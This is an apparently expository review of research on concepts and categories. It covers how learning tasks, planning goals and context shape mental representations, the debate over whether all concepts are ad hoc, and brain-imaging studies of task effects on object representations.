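Inference learners, unlike classification learners, see the category's name before they answer. The psychologists Johansen and Kruschke argued that this could explain the results without any difference in purpose. On their account, inference learners form simple rules that begin with the name, such as "if it's a Deeger, it has long legs". A full set of these rules can look like knowledge of the typical Deeger.

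In *Comparing methods of category learning*, Morgan and Johansen (2020) tested a version of this idea with pictures of rocket ships that differed in their wings, stripe and booster. In their first experiment, 120 students learned one of four pairs of categories, by classification or by inference. The easiest pair needed a rule about one attribute, and the hardest needed all three. Students in both groups mostly reported using rules, and their answers largely matched those rules. Morgan and Johansen concluded that the two tasks did not lead to different kinds of representation, though seeing the category name made inference learners concentrate on rules that used it.

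The rocket ship experiment gives good reason to doubt that inference always gives people a mental picture of the typical member. It is weaker evidence against the finding that the two groups learn different things about the bugs, because its inference learners answered training questions about only one attribute, while those who learned about the bugs answered questions about all five. Inference may produce broader knowledge only when the questions cover more attributes. Many of the students also struggled with every pair except the easiest, and only two of the fifteen inference learners reached the standard for the hardest one.

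*Cognition of relational discovery* (2023) describes work by Goldwater and colleagues on categories whose members share a relation between their features rather than a similar appearance. Inference learners became better at noticing the relation and recognising it in quite different material, but they made more mistakes during training and did worse on new items similar to those they had practised. A teacher who compared the two methods with a quick test at the end of the lesson could therefore choose the wrong one.

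### Using a category after learning it

Using a category can change what people know about it, even after they can identify its members. In experiments that Brian Ross published in 1997 and 1999, people learned to diagnose invented diseases from patients' symptoms and to choose a treatment. Some symptoms indicated a disease equally well but differed in whether they affected the choice of treatment. When people later diagnosed patients from single symptoms, they did better with the ones that had mattered for treatment. This happened even when they learned to choose treatments only after learning to diagnose the diseases.

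Suppose that fever and dizziness are equally good signs of a disease, but only fever determines which drug the patient needs. A doctor who begins prescribing will come to associate fever with the disease more strongly than dizziness, although neither the disease nor its symptoms have changed. The same person learns both symptoms, so differences between people cannot explain the effect. The cause is probably attention, because choosing a treatment gives people extra practice at thinking about the symptoms that determine it.

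Markman and Ross reviewed this research in *Category Use and Category Learning* (2003). They argued that people learn about categories through everything they do with them, including making predictions and solving problems, and that people learn the information each use requires. On this view, an experiment where people only classify things gives a rather narrow picture of learning. A gardener may learn to recognise a weed while working out how to get rid of it, and the depth of its roots will matter to the gardener even if the leaves are enough to identify it.

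### Planning a route through a maze

Experiments can also show a purpose shaping a representation within a few seconds. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) proposed that people planning an action leave out parts of a problem to make it easier to think about. They tested this with fully visible mazes, so participants could choose which parts to consider.

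Each maze was a grid with a start, a goal, some fixed walls in the middle and several blue obstacles. In the model, a person selects a set of obstacles, plans the best route as if no others existed, and then follows the plan in the real maze. A representation's value is

value = utility of the resulting plan − number of obstacles considered

The utility falls by one for each move needed to reach the goal. Suppose the best route takes 12 moves. Obstacle A lies across the direct path, and a planner who ignores it gets stuck. Obstacle B is beside the path, and a planner who ignores it loses half a move on average by bumping into it. Obstacle C is in a distant corner.

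| Obstacles considered | Average moves | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | gets stuck | very low |
| A | 12.5 | −13.5 |
| A and B | 12 | −14 |
| A, B and C | 12 | −15 |

The best representation includes only A. Considering B as well would save half a move, but that is worth less than the effort of thinking about B. In the model, people are more likely to choose better representations, but they don't always find the best one. With the setting that Ho and colleagues fixed in advance, the representation with A alone is about 150 times as likely as the one with A and B.

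In Barsalou's account of planning, a traveller fills slots in a frame, but the frame doesn't specify how many details are worth considering. This work partly answers that question by assuming that each detail takes effort to consider. A person should include a detail only if it improves the plan enough to justify the effort.

### What the planners remembered

In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The model predicted these ratings. It also predicted the ratings of a new group, who had to plan in advance because the obstacles vanished from view after the first move.

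However, people may simply notice whatever they pass. Ho and colleagues could not rule this out with their first mazes, because obstacles that mattered to the plan were often close to the route. They therefore designed four "critical" mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from it. For half of the participants, they also replaced the awareness ratings with a memory test, in which participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which one it had occupied in the maze.

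To compare explanations, the researchers put the model and ten alternatives into one statistical analysis and measured how much worse it fitted the data without each of them. A larger number in this table means that the explanation was harder to do without:

| Measure | Loss without the model | Loss without distance from the route taken |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first mazes | 499 | 1,080 |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 |
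| Memory accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 |
| Confidence in memory, critical mazes | 179 | 0 |

In the first mazes, distance explained people's awareness better than the theory did. In the four critical mazes, where the two explanations made different predictions, people remembered the obstacles that mattered to the plan even when those obstacles were far away. The evidence for the theory therefore comes mainly from these four mazes.

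Two control groups help show that planning was responsible. One group looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a planner's route, so it didn't need to plan. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers controlled for what these two groups remembered.

How people choose what to leave out is harder to explain. To find the best representation of a maze with seven obstacles, the researchers' program solved the maze for all 128 possible sets of obstacles. That is far more work than planning once with all seven, so people could not save effort this way. Ho and colleagues say that the calculation is not meant to describe the steps people take. People might instead search for a route and remember the obstacles that got in the way. The researchers tested two such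 search methods as alternative explanations, and neither accounted for the results, but people could be using others.

Attention also limits which representations people can form. Da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, used similar mazes and found that people formed useful simplified representations more easily when the relevant obstacles were on the same side. The strength of this effect varied considerably from person to person. So a representation that suits the goal can still be hard to form if its parts are scattered.

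### Unlearned or unused?

When a student ignores a Deeger's eyes in rating how typical it is, the rating doesn't show why. The student may never have learned what Deegers' eyes look like, or may know but think them irrelevant because Lokads have the same eyes.

Other tests suggest that some of the information is missing. Chin-Parker and Ross describe earlier experiments in which classification learners, unlike inference learners, did not learn which features tended to occur together within a category. In work with Anderson, they found that classification learners were also worse at saying which category a single feature belonged to. The memory test in the critical mazes suggests the same, since people only had to say where an obstacle had been and still did worse on obstacles irrelevant to their plan. In another version of the task, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over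 them. The model predicted which ones people uncovered, and they had no way to learn the shapes of the rest.

There is also good evidence that people and animals learn things they have no immediate use for. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without a reward. Once there was food at the end, the rats quickly did as well as others that had found food there from the start. They must have learned something about the layout before they had a reason to use it. In the bug experiments, Chin-Parker and Ross thought that inference learners might have noticed which features were diagnostic only during the final test, when they compared what they knew about the two categories. If so, they had learned the facts they needed to tell the categories apart before they used them to do so.

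People can ignore parts of what they see, so what they learn about a category depends on which features the task leads them to look at. Hoffman and Rehder (2010), in *The Costs of Supervised Classification*, tracked people's eyes as they learned categories and then asked them to draw new distinctions between the same items. Classification learners were worse at this than inference learners, partly because they had looked at fewer features and so could remember less about the items. They had also learned to ignore features that had not helped them classify the items, and were slow to look at those features again once they mattered.

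## Are all concepts made for the occasion?

Someone who knows a lot about basketballs does not think of everything they know each time they hear the word. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1980s about how much of a familiar concept stays the same from one use to the next. Some now hold that people build every concept anew each time they use it, and so call all concepts "ad hoc", a much broader use of the term than Barsalou's.

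### Two claims that share a name

Barsalou originally claimed that people group some things together to serve a new goal, and that the resulting categories, such as things to save from a fire, cut across clusters of correlated features. The wider claim is about how people represent any category. On this view, whenever someone thinks about birds, they put together a representation that suits the moment and is never exactly the same twice.

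Either claim could be true without the other. People could retrieve an identical concept of a bird every time and still invent new categories in an emergency. Their concept of a bird could also change every time while the category still followed correlated features, because real birds would have feathers and wings regardless.

Barsalou accepts both claims. He already argued in the 1980s that all concepts vary with the situation. He called this "context dependence" or "concept instability", and has since warned against confusing it with ad hoc categories. Evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the other. For example, people's ability to rank things to save from a fire does not show that their concept of a chair changes from day to day.

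### What "basketball" always brings to mind

The word "basketball" makes people think of something round, whatever the conversation is about. They rarely think about basketballs floating unless someone needs something to hold on to in the water. In *Context-independent and context-dependent information in concepts*, Barsalou (1982) proposed that concepts contain two kinds of properties. Context-independent properties come to mind every time a person encounters the word. The person also knows the context-dependent properties, but these come to mind only when the situation makes them relevant.

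To test this, he had people read a sentence with its subject underlined, then see a property and decide as quickly as they could whether the subject had it. One context-dependent property was that people can walk on a roof. It followed either a sentence about a roof creaking under a repairman's weight or one about a roof renovated before the rainy season. One context-independent property was that a skunk smells, and again the sentence either drew attention to the property or did not.

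A relevant sentence made people quicker to confirm context-dependent properties. It made no reliable difference to context-independent ones, because the word alone had already brought them to mind. In a second experiment, people judged how similar two things were. A context made members of an ad hoc category seem more alike, but had no such effect on members of a common category, whose shared properties come to mind anyway.

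Barsalou's proposal lay between the view that people think of everything they know about a thing each time and the view that the situation alone determines what they think of. His evidence for context-dependent properties is stronger than his evidence for context-independent ones, because he found a difference for the former but inferred the latter from finding no difference, and he could have missed a small effect. Also, a sentence about a skunk under a tree gives the reader no reason to think about smell, but no reason to avoid thinking about it either. By 2015 Barsalou had given up this middle position and was arguing, with colleagues, that concepts have no cores.

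### How far people agree with themselves

In between came his 1987 chapter *The Instability of Graded Structure*, which reviewed several years of experiments on typicality. Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, reports that the average correlation between two people's ratings ranged from .30 to .60 across twenty groups. Barsalou also had people rate the same items twice. *Barsalou: "The instability of graded structure"* (2012), a summary of the chapter on the blog Academic Logbook, gives these approximate figures for how well people agreed with their own earlier judgments:

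| Time between the two ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One hour | .92 |
| One day | .87 |
| One week or more | .80 |

People hardly changed their minds about the best and worst examples. They mostly changed their minds about items in the middle, much as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did about bookends.

A change of situation had larger effects. Students in the United States favoured robins and sparrows when Barsalou asked which birds were typical for Americans, but chose swans and peacocks when he asked them to answer as a Chinese person would. In an experiment by Roth and Shoben (1983), people read that two secretaries gossiped over a beverage during their morning break. They then rated coffee and tea as much more typical beverages than people did without the sentence.

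Barsalou concluded that the stable concept in long-term memory is an "analytic fiction". He proposed that concepts are temporary constructions in working memory, which people build from a much larger body of knowledge to suit the current situation.

### Casasanto and Lupyan's argument

The psychologists Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan took this further. Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggested that the stability of concepts and word meanings may be an illusion, and that people construct even the most stable-seeming ones by the same processes as the obviously improvised ones. They developed the case in a 2015 chapter, *All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts*. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

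1. People use the same concept differently at different times. They judge typicality, list properties and draw boundaries in ways that depend on the moment, the situation and their own history.
2. They do so because the information active in their minds is different each time.
3. No piece of information is active on every occasion, so a concept has no core.
4. A stable concept would need such a core.
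5. Therefore no concept is stable. Concepts only seem stable because the information that people use on one occasion overlaps with what they use on others.

Casasanto and Lupyan describe three sources of variation in concepts, which work over different lengths of time. Brain activity never stops changing, so a person never encounters a word in quite the same state twice. Physical and social cues differ from one situation to the next. Over years, people with different languages, cultures and bodies come to think differently about things like time and colour.

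They accept that people store information. Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Ciclo de vida de un concepto en el marco de la cognición*, explains that they use "concept" for a pattern of information that becomes active briefly in response to cues. On their view, a person draws on a network of stored information rather than retrieving a ready-made concept. A concept is therefore something people do with their minds, and it exists only while they are doing it.

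### Does a different answer mean a different concept?

The 1987 figures support the first step, although a correlation of .80 after a week also shows a good deal of consistency. The second step is harder to establish, because people can give different answers while drawing on the same stored knowledge.

Suppose that each item has a fixed typicality in a person's memory, and that each rating is this fixed value plus some random error. The correlation between two sets of ratings will then be

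correlation = S / (S + E)

where S is how much the stored values vary from item to item and E is how much the errors vary (both as variances). If E is a quarter of S, the correlation is 1/1.25 = .80. Barsalou's figure for a week or more is therefore what one would expect from a perfectly stable concept and a moderately careless rater.

Random error alone does not explain why agreement falls from .92 after an hour to .80 after a week, since people should be equally careless both times. Something in memory may change over several days. But people may also remember some of their earlier ratings after an hour and repeat them, which would raise the one-hour figure without making the concept any more stable.

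Scott points out that typical items belong near one end of the scale and atypical items near the other, while people have more room to vary their ratings of items in the middle. Barsalou later found that people ranked items more consistently than they rated them, which suggests that the scale itself produced some of the variation.

People can also change their decisions about membership without changing the concept. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) describe a model in which people count something as a member if its similarity to the category passes a threshold. If bookends have a similarity of .5 to furniture and a chair has a similarity of .9, someone whose threshold is .45 on Monday and .55 on Tuesday will change their answer about bookends but not about the chair. In the model, the concept a person retrieves may also vary, so a changed answer does not show whether the threshold or the concept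 changed.

Scott objects that participants in the beverage experiment may have answered a different question. Roth and Shoben asked them to rate how well each drink fitted what the word referred to in the sentence. The participants could have worked out a narrower concept, such as "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", and judged coffee against that. Similarly, the students who chose peacocks may have been rating a concept of birds from a Chinese point of view. If so, they built an ad hoc concept, in the original sense, from an unchanged concept of a bird. Conflating the two claims is most misleading here, because the narrower claim can explain evidence that seemed to support the wider one.

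A supporter of the wider claim can reply that every use of a word has some context, so people may always use a narrower concept and never the general one. The Psychonomic Society's *#symbodiment should be #symbodimeaning* makes a related point about a finding that "Kick the ball" activates the brain's motor system more than "Do not kick the ball". Mahon and Hickok had assumed that "kick" means the same in both sentences. The reply argues that it would be circular to defend this by saying that negation doesn't change a word's meaning, and that pointing to the shared word assumes each word goes with a single concept. That is a fair challenge, but the assumption that the meaning changes needs defending too. The brain activity could differ because only "Kick the ball" prompts the reader to imagine moving.

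### Changing the list

People usually rate typicality in a booklet, with a category name at the top of the page and all the items below it. Scott noticed that this layout could make concepts look more stable than they are. If people don't have a ready-made concept of an animal, they could read down the list, work out what the items have in common and rate each one against that. Their ratings would then be bound to match family resemblance.

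Scott had 32 students rate four categories (animals, fish, monsters and superheroes) in booklets. Another 31 students saw the same items one at a time on a computer, mixed at random with items from six other categories, so the surrounding items differed from student to student. The average ratings of the two groups correlated at .90 or more in all four categories. For the other six categories, he compared the computer group with students Rosch had tested about thirty years earlier, and the correlations ranged from .81 to .97.

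Two students from the same group agreed very little about which monsters were typical, with an average correlation of only .22 to .24. With so much disagreement, the average ratings of two groups this size should correlate at about .90 even if the method of testing makes no difference. The actual correlation was .91, so Scott's change of method had no visible effect on the average ratings.

Scott concluded that people can retrieve an invariant concept when they see a category name. His results rule out the idea that people derive the concept solely from the list, but they do not establish his conclusion. Averaging over thirty people removes most of the variation between individuals and from day to day, so the averages could be steady even if each student had improvised. Both groups of students also had the same purpose, and a change of purpose might matter more than a change in the neighbouring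 items.

Scott also considered studies by Bellezza in which people listed examples of categories, or properties of things, from memory and did so again a week later. The overlap for examples was .69 between a person's own lists and .44 between different people's. For properties, it was only about .50 and .20. Scott thinks people are more consistent when they rate items because rating gives them access to a stable structure, while free recall depends on mood and whatever they were just thinking about. But the items in a rating task are also cues, and the same cues could lead people to construct much the same concept each time.

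### Machery's reply and the search for a core

The philosopher Edouard Machery rejects the third step of the argument. He holds that a person's concept of a category includes only the knowledge they retrieve from long-term memory by default, quickly and in every context. The rest of what they know about the category is background knowledge, which they retrieve when a situation calls for it. For example, thinking of a dog might always bring to mind that it barks and has four legs, but bring to mind that it fits under one arm only when the house is on fire. Machery can therefore accept that behaviour varies, because people combine the same default knowledge with different background knowledge.

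Barsalou's 1982 experiment supports this reply, since "round" seems to come to mind by default and "floats" does not. Machery's chapter appeared in the same 2015 book as Casasanto and Lupyan's and drew on behavioural and neuroscientific findings. In *The Conceptual Mind*, a review of that book, Genone finds each side at least partly convincing. The evidence suggests that people retrieve some knowledge by default, but Casasanto and Lupyan give many examples of meanings that shift.

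*Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* argues, against Machery, that most higher thinking uses no default knowledge. It proposes instead that a person has several concepts of the same category, and that the context strongly influences which information they use. An older experiment with the word "piano" shows why this is plausible. The piano's musical properties were relevant when the situation involved making music, and its weight was relevant when the situation involved moving furniture. If neither comes to mind in both situations, it is unclear what the default knowledge of a piano would be. Perhaps it is something plainer, such as that a piano is a large object with keys.

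The strength of Machery's claim depends on how strictly we read "whatever the context". If default knowledge must come to mind in every context, a single good counterexample would remove a property from the concept. A researcher could test, for example, whether people still think of "round" when they read about a basketball flattened by a lorry. If default knowledge need only come to mind in most contexts, Machery's view is easier to defend but closer to that of Casasanto and Lupyan, who expect a lot of overlap between one use of a concept and the next.

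Casasanto and Lupyan's own case against a core draws on Wittgenstein's remarks about the word "game". Chess, football and patience seem to have no single property in common, so nothing could serve as the core of the concept. But this point is about the members of a category, while the third step is about information in people's minds. A person could think of the same typical game every time they heard the word, and judge other activities by their similarity to it, even if no property was common to all games. Hernández-Conde, however, thinks Wittgenstein's remarks count against any theory with invariant concepts, because a fixed prototype would give all games something in common, namely being similar enough to it. That seems too strong, because being similar enough to a typical game is not the sort of shared property that Wittgenstein looked for and failed to find.

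### A stored concept and its use

Defenders of stable concepts also give positive reasons to think that something about a concept persists, and Hernández-Conde sets out two common ones. The first is that people add to what they know about a category over time. Someone who reads that robins can be aggressive will connect this with the robins they saw last winter, which seems to require a lasting concept that they can add the new fact to. The second is that people understand one another, which would be hard if the speaker and the listener each built a different concept from the same word.

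Casasanto and Lupyan answer the second point by saying that all communication is only "good enough". Two people can arrange to meet at a café without having identical concepts of a café. The first point is harder for them to answer. They accept that information stays in memory, but Hernández-Conde complains that they say too little about how memory organises it and so leave half of the process unexplained.

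His solution is to distinguish two meanings of "concept". The stored concept is the record that stays in memory. The instantiated concept is what results when a person uses that record on a particular occasion to classify something or draw an inference. He describes both with a space in which similar things lie close together, like the one Voorspoels and colleagues used to model typicality. Memory has to keep only the location of the category's prototype. The situation determines the rest, including how much each dimension of the space counts.

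The piano shows how this could work. The numbers below are invented and represent stored locations on two dimensions.

| | Heaviness | Use in music |
|---|---|---|
| Piano | 9 | 9 |
| Violin | 1 | 9 |
| Wardrobe | 9 | 1 |

Let the distance between two things be

distance = h × (difference in heaviness) + m × (difference in use in music)

where h and m are how much each dimension matters at the time. For someone planning a concert, h might be 0.1 and m might be 1. The piano is then 0.8 from the violin and 8 from the wardrobe. For someone moving house, the two weights might be the other way round, and the piano is 8 from the violin and 0.8 from the wardrobe. What the piano resembles has completely changed, although every number in the table is the same.

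The alternatives a person has in mind can have a similar effect. Someone choosing only between "chair" and "table" will probably call a stool a chair. If "stool" is also an option, the stool no longer counts as a chair, even though the stored prototype of a chair has not changed. Variation can also come from how distance in the space is measured and from the weight of each competing concept, according to Hernández-Conde.

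If this model is possible, the fourth step fails, because a stored concept can be stable even if different information is active each time. But the model does not show that memory contains a separate record for each concept. Casasanto and Lupyan could accept the calculation and still say that the table is just stored information, and that a concept of a piano exists only once someone has set the weights.

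At that point the disagreement is partly about words. As Genone says, the key question is whether the bodies of knowledge each side describes should be called "concepts". But the disagreement is also partly about how memory stores information. If memory keeps a single record for robins, a fact learned about them in one situation should be fairly easy to use in any other. If the information is scattered, the fact may stay tied to the situation where it was learned. Researchers could teach people new facts about familiar things in one setting and test them in another, while checking that they had not forgotten the facts.

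### Language effects that come and go

A special issue of the journal *Language and Cognition* applies the wider claim to linguistic relativity, the idea that the language people speak influences how they think. Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker have argued that speakers of different languages only show different tendencies on vague tasks, and that their minds have the same structure. The issue's introduction, *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* (Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek, 2026), replies that this objection assumes a fixed concept underlies how people perform on these tasks. If there is no fixed concept, an effect of language on concepts should appear as a temporary effect on a task.

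The studies in the issue provide good evidence that such effects depend on the task:

| Subject | Stronger effect | Weaker or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (a review of experiments) | Tasks that rely heavily on memory | Tasks that need little memory |
| Grammatical gender in Czech | Rating how masculine or feminine an animal seems | Matching an object to a male, female or neutral face |
| Competing genders in Ukrainian and Russian | Neuter nouns included | Neuter nouns left out |

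In the review of colour research, occupying people with another verbal task removed the influence of colour words more consistently when the colour task relied heavily on memory, probably because people remember colours partly by naming them. In the Ukrainian–Russian study, people who had grown up with both languages were slower and less consistent when a noun's gender differed between the two. When the experiment included no neuter nouns, they behaved much like monolingual speakers.

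The Chinese name for October means "month ten", so a Chinese speaker can work out which month comes four months later by adding 4 to 10 and subtracting 12. An English speaker is more likely to count through November, December and January to February. When Zhuang and Vanek replaced month names with numbers, Chinese speakers became faster and English speakers became slower, but the change did not affect the speed of Chinese–English bilinguals.

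This is evidence that task and experience interact, which both sides of the debate expect. It does not rule out something stable behind the results. Athanasopoulos and colleagues explain the calendar results by habits that each group built up over years of using its language, and such habits must last from one calculation to the next.

A study by Casasanto and colleagues also offers evidence on both sides. English speakers usually describe duration as length, as in "a long night", while Greek speakers tend to use words for quantity. When people estimated how long a display lasted, the final length of a growing line misled English speakers, and the fullness of a container misled Greek speakers. The difference remained when participants did a verbal task at the same time, so it probably did not depend on silently describing the display, and something about how they think of time seems to have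 been in place already. Yet after a short period of practice with quantity metaphors, English speakers performed like the Greek speakers. It would be useful to know whether they still did so a month later.

Two of the studies found no clear effect where the researchers had expected one. Chinese–English bilinguals learned to categorise smells over four days, and those given Chinese-sounding labels did no better than those given none. In another study, writing direction made no difference to where people placed the future on a diagram. Athanasopoulos and colleagues treat negative results like these as information about when language matters. That is a sensible way to direct research, but it means that no result, positive or negative, can count against the framework. The same objection appears in the blog post on Barsalou's chapter, which describes his 1987 theory as compatible with almost any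 behaviour. To be testable, the wider claim has to predict which tasks will show an effect. The finding about memory and colour is a start, but the study of duration did not fit it. Athanasopoulos and colleagues could explain the mismatch only afterwards, by suggesting that durations are hard to put into words during the task.

Casasanto himself raises the opposite problem in *Ad Hoc Whorf*. If the situation continually reshapes people's minds, why do most studies find lasting differences between speakers of different languages? He looks for the answer in the contexts in which people use their minds and the different time scales on which language affects them. Someone who speaks Greek all day keeps meeting the same cues, and could build much the same concept each time without having a finished one in memory. One way to test this explanation is to remove the usual cues. The Czech study came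 close to doing this by having Czech speakers do the task in English, which has no grammatical gender for nouns. They still associated things with their Czech gender, and since their surroundings could not have supplied that association, they must already have had it.

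## What a task changes in the brain

The Czech speakers' answers suggest that something in memory outlasts the situation, but each answer comes only at the end of a long process. Brain recordings can show more of how a task affects that process because they measure activity after a person sees an object and before they answer.

A task may change the representation itself, so that a wooden chair evokes a different pattern of activity when someone needs firewood. Alternatively, the pattern may stay much the same while the task changes the readout, meaning which parts of the pattern later stages of processing use and how much weight they give them. The calculation with the piano, the violin and the wardrobe is an example of a change in readout, since only the weights changed.

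### Comparing patterns of activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by a few seconds. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. The responses of a region's voxels to one object form a list of numbers, and the correlation between two such lists measures how similar the response patterns are. Adding the same amount to every voxel's response, or doubling every response, leaves the correlation unchanged, so it does not depend on how active the region is overall.

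To test for an effect of task, researchers show the same objects under different tasks and compare correlations. The figures below are invented.

| | Same object | Different objects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, within one task | .30 | .10 | .20 |
| Region A, between two tasks | .22 | .02 | .20 |
| Region B, within one task | .30 | .10 | .20 |
| Region B, between two tasks | .12 | .07 | .05 |

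The last column shows how well the patterns identify an object. In region A, a change of task lowers every correlation by .08, as would happen if each task added its own activity to all the patterns. The patterns still distinguish a butterfly from a cow as well across tasks as they do within one task. In region B, the butterfly's pattern in one task is hardly more similar to its own pattern in the other task than to the cow's, so the task has changed something about the patterns for individual objects.

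### Which regions keep the same patterns

Harel, Kravitz and Baker (2014), in *Task context impacts visual object processing differentially across the cortex*, used this method with 25 people and eight kinds of object, including butterflies, cows, vases and motorcycles. Participants did three tasks about the picture, such as judging whether the object's outline was red or blue, and three about the object, such as judging whether it was natural or man-made. They did not learn which button meant which answer until after the object had disappeared, so the patterns could not simply reflect a planned movement.

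Early visual cortex, at the back of the brain, behaved like region A, as did the lateral occipital area, which responds to objects. Two other regions behaved more like region B. In the posterior fusiform area, further along the pathway for recognising objects, researchers could identify objects from the patterns less accurately between tasks than within one, though still better than chance. In lateral prefrontal cortex, they could identify objects only within a task.

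Judging by the reported test statistics, the average drop in the fusiform area was about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the drop across people, and the average drop in prefrontal cortex was about 0.4 times. The prefrontal drop would only just be significant on a conventional two-sided test. The evidence for change is therefore moderate in the fusiform area and rather weak in prefrontal cortex.

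A drop of this kind can occur even if the neurons in a region still respond to the same things. Suppose some voxels respond mainly to colour and others mainly to shape. If attention amplifies the colour responses in one task and the shape responses in the other, the object's two patterns will correlate less, although each voxel still responds mainly to the same feature.

Other studies mostly agree that activity patterns in visual cortex are fairly stable across tasks. In *Adaptive coding in the human brain*, features of objects could be identified from activity in primary visual cortex with 56.2% accuracy when they mattered to the task and 55.8% when they did not (chance was 50%). The review *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* concludes that most studies find the task has only a limited effect on higher visual cortex compared with the kind of object. It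 also reports strong effects of task in early visual cortex, but suggests that these may occur because people attend to different places in different tasks.

A preprint, *Dynamic categorization rules alter representations in human visual cortex* (2024), gives more support to reshaping. Participants sorted unfamiliar shapes by several different boundaries. Patterns in visual cortex became more distinct for shapes on opposite sides of whichever boundary was in use, especially for shapes close to it. This result may differ from Harel's because the sorting was harder. A cow and a vase are easy to tell apart, but two shapes on either side of a boundary may be almost identical, so sharpening their early representations could help.

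*Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features* reports that activity patterns in the parahippocampal cortex, a region near the hippocampus, followed the similarity of the objects' concepts when people answered questions such as whether something was a tool. The rank correlation was reliable but very small, at .046. It was .009, and not reliable, when the question was whether the object was symmetrical.

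### When the task has its effect

fMRI is too slow to show whether a task affects an object's representation at once or only after the brain has recognised it. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, can follow changes over milliseconds. Hebart, Bankson and colleagues (2018), in *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, used it with 17 people, the same eight kinds of object and four of Harel's tasks. At each moment they trained a program to tell from the recordings which object or task a person had, and measured how often it was right.

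Information about the object peaked 104 milliseconds after the object appeared. Information about the task began to rise only at 242 milliseconds and peaked at 638. Participants had seen the name of the task two seconds before the object, so the delay was not due to reading the instruction. This favours the readout view for at least the first fifth of a second, when the brain seems to process the object in much the same way whatever the task.

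The task affected the objects' own patterns later still. Between 542 and 833 milliseconds, the program identified objects better when people were judging what they were or how large they would be in real life than when they were judging colour or tilt. This period could have started anywhere from 283 to 658 milliseconds. A program trained on one type of task identified objects just as well in the other. Hebart and colleagues concluded that the task changed the strength of the patterns but not their form.

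That seems to conflict with the results for the fusiform area, but both could be true. MEG combines signals from many regions, and Hebart and colleagues point out that this could hide a change in one of them. And because fMRI adds up activity over several seconds, the changes in the fusiform area could all have happened after the object was recognised.

To combine timing with location, the researchers compared the similarities between MEG patterns at each moment with the similarities between patterns in Harel's scans. After an object appeared, visual regions carried information about both the object and the task, and the task's relative contribution increased from early visual cortex to the fusiform area. Frontal and parietal regions mostly carried information about the task. The fusiform area also carried some information about the task just before the object appeared, so the task could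 bias processing earlier than the main results suggest. Because this analysis reused Harel's scans, it does not independently confirm where the effects occur.

### Searching a film

The strongest evidence for reshaping comes from Çukur, Nishimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Attention during natural vision warps semantic representation across the human brain*. Five men watched an hour of film clips while keeping their eyes on a fixed point. They searched for people half the time and for vehicles the other half, and saw the same clips in both searches. The researchers labelled every second of film with the objects and actions in it, using 935 categories, and then estimated each voxel's tuning, or how strongly it responds to each category.

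About 60% of voxels in the cortex changed their tuning between the two searches. On average, the voxels whose responses the researchers could predict well shifted towards whatever the men were looking for. The shifts were small in early visual areas and larger further forward. A few regions shifted away from the target, perhaps because they help detect distractions or errors.

The shifts also affected things the men were not looking for. When they searched for people, the patterns for animals and body parts became more like the pattern for people. When they searched for vehicles, the patterns for tools, devices and structures became more like the pattern for vehicles. To check that spotting a target did not cause the shifts, the researchers analysed the parts of the film without people or vehicles, and the shifts were still present.

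The researchers also rescaled each voxel's responses within each search, so the results cannot come from a voxel simply becoming more active. But a change in tuning can result from a simpler change one stage earlier. Suppose a voxel's response is

response = p × (signal from cells that prefer people) + v × (signal from cells that prefer vehicles)

If p and v are both 1, the voxel responds equally to equally strong signals of either kind. If attention doubles p, the voxel responds twice as strongly to people, though none of the cells sending the signals has changed its preference. Çukur and colleagues accept that voxel tuning can change this way, but argue that this cannot explain the shifts when no targets were present, because cells tuned only to people or vehicles then had nothing to respond to. But cells that respond to both people and animals would still have been active, and attention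 could have amplified their signals.

The formula also shows why the question of reshaping or readout has no single answer for the whole brain. Changing p and v changes how the later region reads signals from the earlier cells and also reshapes the later region's own representation. It is more useful to ask how far along the pathway the patterns begin to depend on the task.

Later work extends the finding to other tasks. Shahdloo (2022) reported similar shifts when people searched films for kinds of action. In *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation*, Nastase, Connolly and colleagues (2017) had people watch clips of animals while attending either to what the animals were doing or to what kind they were. They also argued that attention reshapes semantic representation.

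In the most recent study, *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks*, Zhang and Gallant (2026) compared five men watching films with six people driving a car through a virtual city. The drivers' brains gave more weight to vehicles and traffic signs. Driving is closer to everyday goals than pressing a button whenever a car appears, but the comparison is weaker evidence about goals because the two groups consisted of different people who saw different things. The film-watchers also kept their eyes on one point, while the drivers could look wherever they liked. Zhang and Gallant call the study exploratory for reasons like these.

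### Burning a chair or anchoring a boat

Activity patterns depend most clearly on what a person wants in the frontal lobes. It is less certain that they do so in parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain. Harel and colleagues could easily tell from parietal activity which task someone was doing, but they could recognise objects from their patterns equally well within and between tasks. In contrast, Bracci, Daniels and Op de Beeck (2017), in *Task Context Overrules Object- and Category-Related Representational Content*, found that parietal and frontal areas represented the properties relevant to the task, while areas lower in the brain also represented irrelevant ones. Their tasks concerned either an object's category or the action that goes with it. Parietal cortex helps to guide movement, so a question about actions may be more likely to change its patterns than one about colour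 or size.

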